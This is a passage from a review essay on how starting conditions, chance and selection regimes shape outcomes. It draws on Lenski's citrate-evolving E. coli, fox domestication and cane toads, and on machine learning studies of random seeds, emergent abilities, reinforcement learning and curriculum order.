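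Much of what followed was the same in all twelve flasks. Blount reports that every population became better at growing in this liquid, quickly at first and then more slowly. The cells grew larger, and all twelve populations lost the ability to live on the sugar ribose. At least three genes changed in every population, but when the same gene mutated in several flasks, the exact mutation usually differed. Someone who knew the starting clone and the liquid could have had coarse control over the outcome but could not have chosen the mutations.

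The liquid contains a little glucose, which the bacteria eat, and about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. The citrate comes from an old recipe and helps keep iron dissolved. *E. coli* normally can't take up citrate when oxygen is present, and biologists use this to identify the species.

In January 2003, one flask became unusually cloudy, which meant it held far too many cells. Every earlier case had been contamination, so the team discarded the population, although they had found no foreign bacteria in it. They restarted it from the sample frozen at generation 33,000, and it became cloudy again within three weeks. This time, tests showed that the bacteria were living on citrate.

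Later work found that cells able to use citrate weakly had appeared just before generation 31,500, so the restarted population probably already contained some. A copying error had duplicated a stretch of DNA and put an inactive gene for a citrate transporter next to a switch that is on when oxygen is present. Extra copies of this arrangement then strengthened the ability to use citrate.

### How often citrate use came back

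Citrate use may have taken so long to evolve either because it needed one extremely rare mutation, which was equally likely at any time, or because it depended on earlier mutations that this population happened to have. If the first explanation were right, the original clone would be as likely to evolve the trait as its descendants from generation 30,000.

*Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation* (Blount, Borland and Lenski, 2008) tested this with three sets of replays started from clones that could not use citrate. The clones ranged from the original ancestor to those from generation 32,500.

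| Replays | Cultures | Cultures in which citrate use evolved |
|---|---|---|
| Daily transfers, as in the original experiment | 72 | 4 |
| Cells spread on plates containing citrate | 340 | 5 |
| A larger set of plates | 2,800 | 8 |

The ability to use citrate evolved 17 times in 3,212 cultures, and never in those started from clones from before generation 20,000. Across all their tests, the researchers found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion ancestral cells, or among 9 trillion cells from 60 clones taken from the first 15,000 generations. They concluded that at least one potentiating mutation had arisen by generation 20,000.

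These results support path dependence, but they also show that a favourable history gives little control, since even the later clones usually failed to evolve the trait. An experimenter who wanted citrate users and had only the frozen samples would do better to start from generation 30,000 than from the ancestor, but would still need many cultures.

Identifying the earlier mutations has been harder. Blount found that three lineages had coexisted in the flask for more than 10,000 generations, and that all three contained clones able to evolve citrate use, which suggests that several mutations contributed. *Evolution of a cross-feeding interaction following a key innovation*, a later paper from Lenski's group, gives a more specific explanation. Some bacteria had evolved to feed on acetate that others released, and this seems to have changed their metabolism so that taking up citrate went from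 harmful to slightly beneficial. Large improvements in growth on glucose had also become rare by then, so weak citrate users could survive without a much fitter rival displacing them.

### The same trait in a few weeks

Van Hofwegen, Hovde and Minnich (2016), in *Rapid Evolution of Citrate Utilization by Escherichia coli by Direct Selection*, produced citrate-using *E. coli* much faster. They grew the bacteria in liquid where citrate was the only food, or where the other food ran out after about six generations. In most of the experiments, they left the bacteria for a week before moving 1% to a fresh flask. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some after as few as 12 generations.

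Twelve of the flasks started from Lenski's ancestral strain and held the same concentration of citrate as his flasks, along with a little glucose or glycerol. Bacteria that could use citrate appeared in six of them within nine weeks. Five of the six held glycerol, and one held glucose at the same concentration as in Lenski's flasks. In Lenski's experiment, only one of the twelve populations had evolved the trait after 30 years, as Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) note in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*.

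Van Hofwegen and colleagues think the daily transfers explain most of this difference. Extra copies of the transporter gene take resources to maintain and help only after the glucose has gone. In Lenski's flasks, that period is short, and fresh glucose then favours the fastest growers. The new mutants also took four to seven days to start growing in fresh citrate liquid. If a mutant lineage didn't divide for four days, daily transfers would cut it to $0.01^4$, or one hundred-millionth, of its original size, while a single weekly transfer would cut it to one hundredth.

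Van Hofwegen and colleagues concluded that the trait's rarity was an artefact of Lenski's conditions. They estimated that, without selection for citrate use, the required mutations would occur together in about one cell in 100 trillion, and Lenski's team had screened close to that many cells. On this account, the long wait can be explained without any special history. Roth and Maisnier-Patin (2016), in *Reinterpreting Long-Term Evolution Experiments*, likewise ask whether intermittent selection, rather than historical contingency, caused the delay.

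Lenski and Blount replied in a 2016 blog post that they accepted the experiments but not the interpretation. They seem right about the main point. A replay compares different histories under the same regime, while Van Hofwegen and colleagues mostly compared different regimes. They did not test whether later clones from Lenski's flask evolved the trait more easily than the ancestor. Chance alone also doesn't explain why the replays succeeded only with later clones. Minnich and Hovde (2025) restated their side of the dispute in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*.

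The two sets of results are compatible because how rare a trait is depends on the regime. The trait was rare under daily transfers and depended on the population's history, but it was common under weekly transfers, where an ordinary starting strain was enough. A designer who runs a system twelve times without seeing some harmful behaviour has therefore learned little about how often it would appear under different pressures, even from the same starting state.

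### Replays in software

Evolution is much easier to replay in a computer, because researchers can save the whole population and control the random seed. Daniel Wagenaar and Christoph Adami (2004) used Avida, a system in which small programs copy themselves with errors and compete for processing time. They wanted to separate the effects of adaptation, history and chance. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* also distinguishes these three influences.

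A small example shows how to separate the effects of adaptation, history and chance. Suppose two populations with different pasts enter a new environment and score 10 and 30 there. We make three copies of each and let them evolve. The copies of the first population end at 48, 50 and 52, and those of the second at 58, 60 and 62. Adaptation has raised the overall average from 20 to 55. History explains the 10-point gap that remains between the two groups' averages, down from 20 at the start. Chance explains the differences among copies of the same population.

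Wagenaar and Adami found that adaptation mattered most when the new environment was very different from the old one, and that history had more influence when the two were similar. But populations that had evolved few computing abilities in their first environment could not acquire them in the second. Strong selection can therefore erase some differences between starting points, but others still limit how a population can evolve.

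How much history seems to matter also depends on what researchers measure. As its title indicates, the virus study found that past evolution affected the viruses' genes but not their measured traits. A designer who cares only about the traits would therefore see an attractor, even though the genes show path dependence.

Ferguson and Lalejini used replays to find out when success becomes likely. They evolved programs for the simple task of labeling a number "small" if it was below 1,000, "large" if it was above 2,000, and neither otherwise. They ran 1,000 populations of 500 programs each for 200 generations. More than half got stuck with a best program that passed 75% of the training cases, and only three found a perfect solution.

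They then replayed those three populations 100 times from every generation up to the one where the solution appeared, for a total of nearly 37,000 runs. In one population, the best score rose from 48% to 75% at generation 28, but the chance of eventual success hardly changed. At generation 39, that chance jumped from 1% to 40% while the best score stayed at 75%. By generation 57, almost every replay succeeded, although the original population took another 18 generations to find the solution. In a second population, the chance of success rose from 5% to 62% when the best score rose by one percentage point.

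With 100 replays, an estimate of 40% could easily be off by ten points, but sampling error can't explain a jump from 1% to 40%. The third population evolved past 75% without becoming more likely to succeed, and its chances sometimes fell substantially. In earlier work that Ferguson and Lalejini describe, a single harmful mutation made digital organisms 64 percentage points more likely to evolve a form of learning. The mutation that produced the learning came 26 steps later.

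This makes it hard to steer evolution by watching scores. The best score was the same at generations 38 and 39, even though the population had gone from unlikely to likely to evolve learning. Removing every organism with a harmful mutation would have eliminated the mutation that made learning likely. Replays can reveal such changes only afterwards, because using them to measure a population's chance of evolving learning takes longer than letting the run finish.

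Ferguson and Lalejini examined three successful populations on one small problem, and they say it is unknown whether such findings carry over to other populations or systems. The problem also has a fixed answer, so it isn't open-ended. Ecoffet and colleagues propose forking open-ended AI runs, which would apply the same method to systems without a fixed answer.

### Breeding tame foxes

In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness, and Lyudmila Trut later took over the experiment. In each generation, the researchers tested how the foxes reacted to people and let only the tamest breed. They limited the foxes' contact with people and did not train them, so that any change would come from selection rather than upbringing.

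Trut reported in 1999 that 18% of the pups in the tenth generation belonged to the tamest class, which sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters' hands. The proportion reached 35% by the twentieth generation and later rose to 70–80%. Ecoffet and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that people can reshape the products of an open-ended process after it has made them.

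Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curly tails or white patches, as many domestic animals do. Many biologists took this to mean that selecting for tameness alone produces the other traits as side effects. If so, a designer who selects for one disposition might get other traits along with it.

Kathryn Lord and colleagues challenged this conclusion in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2019). They traced Belyaev's foxes to fur farms in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. Photographs and records from before the experiment show that some farm foxes had white patches and some were friendly to people. So at least some of the traits attributed to Belyaev's selection were already present in the stock he started with.

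This weakens the claim about side effects much more than the claim about tameness. The Russian researchers also bred a line for aggression and kept a third without selecting for behaviour. All three lines came from farm-bred foxes and lived in similar conditions, but the tame foxes approached people while the aggressive ones attacked, so shared ancestry can't explain that difference. Farm ancestry may explain why selection worked so quickly, since generations of farm life had probably already removed the foxes that coped worst with people.

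### Separating the start from the selection

The bacterial experiments separate the effects of the starting strain and the regime more cleanly, because Van Hofwegen and colleagues varied both. In the low-citrate flasks with weekly transfers, citrate use evolved in 15 of 16 flasks of a common laboratory strain, but in only 10 of 24 flasks of Lenski's ancestral strain and a close relative. Lenski's strain has a defect in the system that recovers succinate, a nutrient that cells lose when they take in citrate. Its mutants used citrate only weakly throughout the experiment.

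None of the cultures started from bacteria without the transporter gene evolved citrate use. Bacteria without a gene for recovering succinate evolved the trait only once, after 134 days. So the starting genome could apparently block or delay the trait, while the regime determined whether bacteria capable of evolving it did so in weeks or almost never.

Blocking a trait through the initial conditions is attractive for safety because it needs no later supervision, but it works only while there is no other route to the trait. The trait evolved once without the succinate gene, and that mutant could use succinate again, which suggests that evolution had found a substitute for the gene. The trait did not evolve in a few months of experiments without the transporter gene, but that doesn't rule out a similar substitute.

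### The theory of evolutionary control

In *Steering and controlling evolution* (2023), Michael Lässig, Ville Mustonen and Armita Nourmohammad set out a general theory of how to intervene in evolution. A controller gathers information about an evolving population, then changes its environment or the selection on it to move it towards a goal or stop it from escaping control. The theory covers engineered molecules, drug treatments and vaccines, and includes both the benefits and the drawbacks of control.

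The standard equation of animal breeding shows why measuring the population helps:

$$R = h^2 S.$$

Here $S$ is how far the chosen parents exceed their generation's average, $h^2$ is the trait's heritability, and $R$ is the resulting change in the next generation's average. Suppose a breeder wants to raise the average by 20 points in ten generations and believes the heritability is 0.4. An open-loop plan would choose parents 5 points above average every generation, for a predicted gain of 0.4 × 5 × 10 = 20 points. If the heritability is really 0.3, the expected gain is only 15 points. If chance also moves the average by about 1 point per generation, the total gain will have a standard deviation of about 3.2 points.

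A closed-loop breeder measures the average each generation, divides the remaining distance by the number of generations left, and selects for that much change. Repeated measurement makes up for most of what the breeder didn't know at the start, so even one who never corrects the mistaken heritability ends up only about 1 point short on average, with a standard deviation of 1.1.

Feedback can be too slow, however. Influenza vaccine takes months to produce, so health authorities must choose the strains before they know which will dominate the next season. Lässig and colleagues call this pre-emptive control and argue that its success depends on how predictable evolution is. The controller also needs to measure the right thing. A fox breeder can see tameness, but the most important change in Ferguson and Lalejini's first population did not show up in its score.

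### Releases that nobody could take back

In 1935, Australian scientists introduced cane toads to Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did nothing to control the beetles but spread widely, and their poison killed native predators that tried to eat them. Ecoffet and colleagues mention this case along with "killer bees", which resulted from an attempt to increase honey production.

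The people who released the toads chose the species, the place and the date, but had very little control after that. They couldn't decide which toads bred or recall them when the plan failed. The toads also kept evolving. In 2006, Ben Phillips and colleagues reported that toads at the front of the invasion had longer legs than those in longer-established populations, and that the front was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first. The fastest toads had reached new territory first and bred with one another there, so the invasion had in effect selected for speed, which nobody had intended.

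Some releases work as planned. In the 1920s, Australia introduced a South American moth to control prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun large areas of farmland. The moth's caterpillars eat little except prickly pear cacti, and scientists had checked that they would not attack crops. Within about ten years, the caterpillars had destroyed most of the cactus. The moth's narrow diet, part of its starting state, lasted well enough for the plan to work with little correction. But people later released the moth in the Caribbean, and in 1989 it turned up in Florida, where it now feeds on native cacti.

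## Machine learning experiments that vary the starting point

Machine learning researchers can vary a starting point more precisely than biologists can. They can rerun training with only the random seed changed, or replace the base model and keep the later training the same.

### Fifty runs at five sizes

A language model's seed normally determines its starting weights and the order of its training data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) measured the seed's effect by comparing ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs used the same text, code and settings.

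At every size, the models' answers began to improve after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps, and final accuracy was similar across seeds. The two exceptions were both 410-million-weight models whose errors suddenly spiked during training. Statistics of their weights looked unusual long before their scores fell. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 steps to predict a run's final performance reliably, so using these predictions to abandon bad runs early would save at most a sixth of the computation.

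Models with similar accuracy still gave different answers. The researchers measured this with Cohen's kappa, which compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of questions on which the two models agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. Suppose two models answer 80 questions with four options each, and each gets 48 right. Both are right on 38 questions, and each is right on 10 that the other gets wrong. Both are wrong on the other 22, and they choose the same wrong option on 12 of these. They agree on 38 + 12 = 50 questions, or 62.5%. If each model chooses every option equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so kappa is (0.625 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.5. The models have the same accuracy but give different answers to 30 of the 80 questions.

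In the experiment, kappa between seeds was also about 0.5 from around step 10,000 onward. It was higher near step 1,000, at about 0.7, probably because the untrained models all tended to choose the same wrong answers. Some of the later disagreement must come from questions that the models were too weak to answer, where different seeds produced different guesses. The result doesn't show that models that could answer the questions correctly would disagree as much.

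### When the runs drift apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to find out when the differences arise. They compared the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)},$$

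where $p(s)$ and $q(s)$ are the two models' probabilities for token $s$. The divergence is zero if the models make identical predictions and grows as their predictions differ. Averaged over pairs of seeds and thousands of places in a text, it went through four phases:

| Training steps | What the models are learning | Difference between seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Very little; all tokens are about equally likely | Small and steady |
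| 16 to 256 | How common each token is | Shrinks quickly |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use the preceding words | Grows quickly |
| After 2,000 | Better use of context | Shrinks slowly in larger models |

Models trained from different seeds improved at predicting the text throughout training, even while they were diverging from one another. The larger models converged again faster, but the smallest ended training about as far apart as they had begun.

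Models trained from different seeds made the most similar predictions for common tokens and for function words such as "the" and "of". Their predictions were less similar for nouns, verbs and adjectives, and for rare tokens they were further apart at the end of training than at the start. This suggests that training has something like an attractor for patterns that are very common in the data, while the seed has more influence on rare ones. Fehlauer and colleagues used only five seeds, including one of the two outliers at the largest size, so they may have underestimated how similar normal large runs are.

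*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four training runs of one small model produced very similar large-scale internal structure, but the details differed.

### Equal test scores and unequal behaviour

Similar scores on familiar text are weak evidence that models will handle unfamiliar cases alike. In 2020, Thomas McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained weights, and the random seed changed only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small added layer. On the usual test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

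The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%. A model can do well on the usual test by predicting that one sentence implies another whenever both contain the same words, and the training data did too little to rule out this shortcut.

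Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called the general problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on the usual test but behave differently elsewhere. In medical imaging, for example, they found that models that graded photographs of eyes equally well differed more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from training. Fixing the data, architecture and required score therefore does not determine how a model will behave in new situations, which an open-ended system is supposed to create.

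Results still vary between seeds in larger models, although there is less evidence because each run costs so much. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight runs of models with 1.3 billion weights. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly between seeds, even when the researchers fixed the data order and changed only the starting weights. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a much smaller spread across three seeds, with average scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tasks, but scores on a separate grammar test differed by 1.6 points. Averages tend to vary less than individual scores. For example, if scores on ten tests varied independently with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points.

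*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a much larger model, with 35 billion weights, to reason in Greek. The researchers repeated one recipe with three seeds. Accuracy varied more between the seeds than between any of the recipes they tried, and the model failed to give its answer in the requested form between 3% and 41% of the time, depending on the seed. But it always reasoned in Greek and at about the same length. Three runs are few, and all began from the same base model. Still, the recipe clearly gave the researchers coarse control over how the model worked, but not fine control over how well it performed.

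Fixing only part of the seed doesn't reduce the variation between training runs much. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) trained models with 300 million weights and measured the standard deviation of their final loss. It was 0.0082 when both starting weights and data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights did, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the two sources acted independently, varying both should have given about 0.0105. Almost any small disturbance seems able to produce most of the variation.

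### Abilities that some seeds never acquire

The seed matters most for abilities that a model either has or lacks. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models of different sizes, using hundreds of seeds for each size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits. They then tested the models on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some runs handled the longer numbers well while the rest mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size.

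Averages are misleading in such cases. If 30% of runs score 90% and the rest score zero, the average is 27%, but no run scores near 27%. Someone who trains one model at each size may also think an ability appears suddenly at a particular size, when only its probability has increased.

Zhao and colleagues could not afford to train large models hundreds of times, so they took two existing models from Alibaba's Qwen family, replaced their final layers with random weights, and retrained each 80 times, with different random seeds, on news text mixed with multiple-choice questions. When 10% of the data were questions, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion weights again split into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20% questions, every run learned the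 format. So did every run of the 1.5-billion-weight model with only 10%. The designer could therefore make an uncertain outcome reliable by changing the data or the size of the model, but learning an answer format is quite a modest ability.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied the PolyPythias models to find the cause. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At each of the two largest sizes, the models from all ten seeds learned it, but at different times.

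The ability appeared abruptly when the models learned which parts of the preceding text to use. These models have attention heads, which determine how much each earlier token affects the next prediction. Copying a sequence requires some heads that link each token to the one before it and others that find where the sequence occurred earlier. Baherwani and colleagues took the attention patterns of 16 heads from a model just after the ability appeared and imposed them on the same model from just before. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that learning these patterns had been the bottleneck.

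Larger models learn any given ability more reliably, but they may also have harder abilities that they learn only with some random seeds. An open-ended learner that keeps attempting tasks at the limit of its ability might therefore remain sensitive to chance however large it is. The experiments don't test this directly, since each tracked a short list of simple tasks chosen in advance.

The architecture can also rule out an ability. In the addition experiment, single-layer models added numbers of the training length perfectly but never handled the longer numbers, however wide the models were. As with the bacteria that lacked the transporter gene, this doesn't prove that there is no other route to the ability.

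### Two base models with the same later training

When researchers apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained model, that model is part of the initial conditions. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared two models with about 3 billion weights each, one from the Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Both learned to play Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

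Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores and went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning, after which Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. The researchers noticed that Qwen already tended to check its results and abandon approaches that weren't working, while Llama rarely did either. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that sometimes appears in successful attempts, so they suspected that Llama did these things too rarely for training to build on them.

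They tested the idea by fine-tuning Llama on worked examples that showed these habits and two others, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. The same reinforcement learning then brought Llama up to Qwen's level. The fine-tuning worked just as well when every example reached a wrong answer. When the examples contained empty reasoning or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama stayed at 30–35%. The improvement therefore came from the habits and not from correct solutions or longer answers.

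Priming on one game might teach something specific to that game, so Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical web pages selected for the same habits. This also allowed Llama to match Qwen. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the original comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many other ways. But the researchers measured success on only one kind of puzzle.

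The starting scores did not predict the difference, much as in Ferguson and Lalejini's replays of evolving programs. A designer who wants to predict how a base model will develop therefore needs to examine how it approaches problems as well as how many it solves. Starting weights can also matter in less visible ways, since some traits pass from one model to another through training data only when the two models share starting weights.

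### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Since 2025, researchers have argued about whether reinforcement learning can give a base model new abilities or only makes its existing behaviour more likely. The debate has mostly been about mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers and give the reward automatically. If reinforcement learning only makes existing behaviour more likely, a designer could find out what the trained model will be able to do by testing the base model thoroughly, but the base model is a weaker guide if training can add new abilities.

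The dispute turns on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of success on one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

In practice, researchers don't know $p$. They make $n$ attempts, where $n$ is at least $k$, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate pass@k as $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

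Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves one with probability 0.3 and the other with probability 0.02. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the easier problem with probability 0.9 but never solves the harder one. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model can solve only the easier one.

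Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but the base models overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems in 128 attempts than its trained version. On a competition test, the trained model solved almost no problems that the base model had not. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what such training can achieve. Models trained on a stronger model's written solutions, by contrast, solved more problems than their base model at every number of attempts.

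Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, saw a similar crossover on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The table shows the percentage of problems solved by Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights:

| Attempts | 4B base | 4B trained | 8B base | 8B trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3 | 19.8 | 19.8 | 28.3 |
| 16 | 31.0 | 39.4 | 38.6 | 50.1 |
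| 128 | 52.5 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 60.6 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 61.4 | 68.3 | 66.8 |

Lucky guesses could explain part of this. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would have a 23% chance of including the right one. This favours base models, whose answers are more varied. Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning by hand on some of the hardest problems and found at least one valid solution for most of those the base model had answered correctly. They saw the same crossover in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

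### The case for new abilities

Reinforcement learning can't reward a solution that the model never produces. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and training samples eight answers, the chance that any of them is right is about 0.8%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that ordinary training doesn't move beyond the base model's limit because correct answers to such problems are too rare to provide a training signal. It suggests that longer training or better-chosen problems might get past it.

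Some experiments suggest that training can add abilities the starting model lacked. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports that models trained on programming puzzles made almost no progress for a long time and then improved abruptly. Someone who stopped during the plateau would have concluded that training could not add the ability. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) reports that some problems outside a base model's reach became solvable during training. This result needs careful comparison with the base model. If the base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it will usually fail in all of its first 256 attempts, but it has a 23% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 without any training.

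In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained the model only on problems it had failed in all eight initial attempts. The trained model then beat the base model on difficult tests even with 256 attempts, a result that is harder to explain by luck. They argue that ordinary training spends too long on problems the model can already solve, which makes its answers less varied. A model's pass@256 may therefore fall even if it has gained new abilities, because it has lost old ones.

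*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) suggests that new abilities could arise when training makes a model more reliable at simple steps, which it can then combine into longer solutions. If a solution needs ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90%, it succeeds about once in three. Whether this counts as a new ability or an improvement in old ones depends partly on how "new ability" is defined.

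Studies of the models' internals have not settled the matter. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were absent early in training and present at the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be true, since a model can gain some new features without changing how it represents arithmetic errors.

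### What training changed in the outputs

Zhang and colleagues measured how much of a trained model's advantage over its base model comes from a few token choices. They let the base model write, but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. These substitutions made up about 4% of the text but recovered 90.5% of the improvement on single attempts. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model usually did, recovered 35% on its own.

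The position of these changes mattered a lot. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when the researchers inserted "Wait" by a fixed rule, the base model's accuracy fell from 10% to 4.5%. The hybrid borrowed few tokens, but its answers were almost twice as long as the base model's because each borrowed token influenced everything after it.

With 256 attempts, the smaller hybrid solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4%. So the trained model's choices were useful on problems it often failed to solve on its own. The hybrid's lead over the base model was less certain, with an interval from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that training created solutions the base model could never have produced.

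*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes the dispute as unresolved and suggests that the result depends on how well the base model can already solve the problems. Hard problems add little to the average score but contribute most to extending the range of problems the model can solve, and long training gives the model time to adapt to them. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that rewards create abilities only when combined with something that changes what the model can reach, such as search, interaction with an environment, or new information. Open-ended systems usually have at least one of these, so the limit that Yue and colleagues found in short training on fixed problems may not apply to them. Yue and colleagues also left open whether longer training would overcome that limit.

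Even if the limit does hold, testing a base model may not show where it lies. Suppose a base model does something dangerous once in 100,000 attempts. A tester who makes 256 attempts has about a 0.3% chance of seeing it. But Yue and colleagues' training setup sampled 1,024 answers at every step, so the behaviour could occur about once every 100 steps. If it earned a reward, training would make it more common, even though the tester had probably never seen it in the base model.

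### What the starting point fixed

In these studies, a model's architecture, data and size largely determined its average performance, the stages of its learning and its predictions of common words. The base model's habits strongly influenced how much it gained from later training. Designers could choose all of these in advance. The seed affected individual answers, behaviour in unfamiliar cases and whether a model learned skills that were difficult for its size. A designer can fix the seed too, but cannot know beforehand which seed will give the desired result. They have to train several models, test them and keep the best, which is closed-loop steering.

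None of the seed experiments was open-ended. The models learned from a fixed body of text, so two models that answered a question differently were still trained on the same text afterwards. If each model's answers had determined what it learned next, early differences might have grown, as they do in a Pólya urn. Reinforcement learning comes a little closer to this, because the model learns from its own attempts, but in these experiments people had chosen the problems and already knew the answers.

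## Machine learning experiments that vary the order of training

In the seed experiments, researchers changed the order of the data only by shuffling it differently. In a curriculum, a teacher chooses the order deliberately, usually putting easy material first. The order could affect how fast a learner improves, how good it eventually becomes, or which of several equally good solutions it reaches. If it affects only speed, a designer can use it to save computing time but will end up with much the same system. To isolate the effect of order, researchers give every learner the same examples and change only when each one appears.

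### Starting small

In 1993, the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial grammar. In a sentence like "the dogs that the boy chases bark", the network must retain the plural "dogs" to predict "bark" rather than "barks". It failed when trained on the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when training began with simple sentences and moved gradually to complex ones. It also succeeded on the full mixture when Elman limited its memory to a few words at first. He suggested that children's limited memory might help them learn language in the same way.

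Douglas Rohde and David Plaut failed to confirm Elman's finding in 1999. Their networks learned the language when trained on all of it from the start. Beginning with simple sentences gave no advantage, and it became a disadvantage when they made the language more like English. They suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full mixture largely because its starting weights were too small. If so, the simple sentences had compensated for a poor choice of initial conditions.

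Yoshua Bengio and colleagues revived the idea in 2009 and called it curriculum learning. In their experiments, training on easy examples first helped networks recognise simple shapes and predict words. Over the next decade, some researchers reported gains from starting with easy examples, others reported gains from starting with hard ones, and others found no gain from either.

### Twenty-five thousand image classifiers

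In *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), Wu, Dyer and Neyshabur tested these claims by training more than 25,000 networks to classify photographs. They scored each image's difficulty by how consistently other networks, trained without that image, classified it correctly. Training began with part of the dataset and added the rest according to one of 180 schedules. They ran each schedule with the images ordered from easiest to hardest, from hardest to easiest, and at random.

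With the usual amount of training, no order reliably beat ordinary shuffled training. Many schedules looked better than the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 would beat the average by about 2.7 standard deviations even if none made any difference. Wu and colleagues therefore also ran ordinary training 540 times and picked the best results in the same way, and the apparent advantage disappeared.

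Easy-first order did help when the researchers stopped training after 1% or 5% of the usual number of steps. At 1%, starting with a small set of images helped even in random order, so sequence explains only part of that gain. Easy-first order also helped a great deal when they gave between 20% and 80% of the images random labels. But at two of the four noise levels, the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images, so they worked by leaving out bad data.

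Similar networks also learned images in roughly the same order, even when the data were shuffled. Showing easy images first barely changed this order, but showing hard images first made networks learn the hard ones sooner. Easy-first training may add little because networks already learn the easy images first.

### Why early lessons can leave no trace

*An Analytical Theory of Curriculum Learning in Teacher-Student Networks* (Saglietti, Sarao Mannelli and Saxe, 2021) gives a mathematical account of how the order of training examples affects a very simple network. The network has to sort lists of numbers into two classes. Half the numbers in each list determine the class, and the other half are irrelevant. The irrelevant numbers are all zero in easy examples and vary at random in hard ones.

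When the network sees each example only once, easy-first order speeds up learning. The irrelevant numbers in the easy examples are zero, and a zero doesn't change the weight attached to it, so the network at first adjusts only its relevant weights. Those weights are already roughly right when the noisy examples begin. However, Saglietti and colleagues found that easy-first order only modestly improves the final accuracy. If the starting weights are large, hard-first order can be best, perhaps because easy examples don't correct large weights on irrelevant numbers.

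The benefit disappears if the network trains on each batch of examples until it stops improving. In this model, the loss is shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and training on the last batch always ends there. For example, if the network has one weight $w$ and the last batch has the loss $(w-3)^2$, training ends at $w = 3$ whether the earlier batches left the weight at 1 or at −5.

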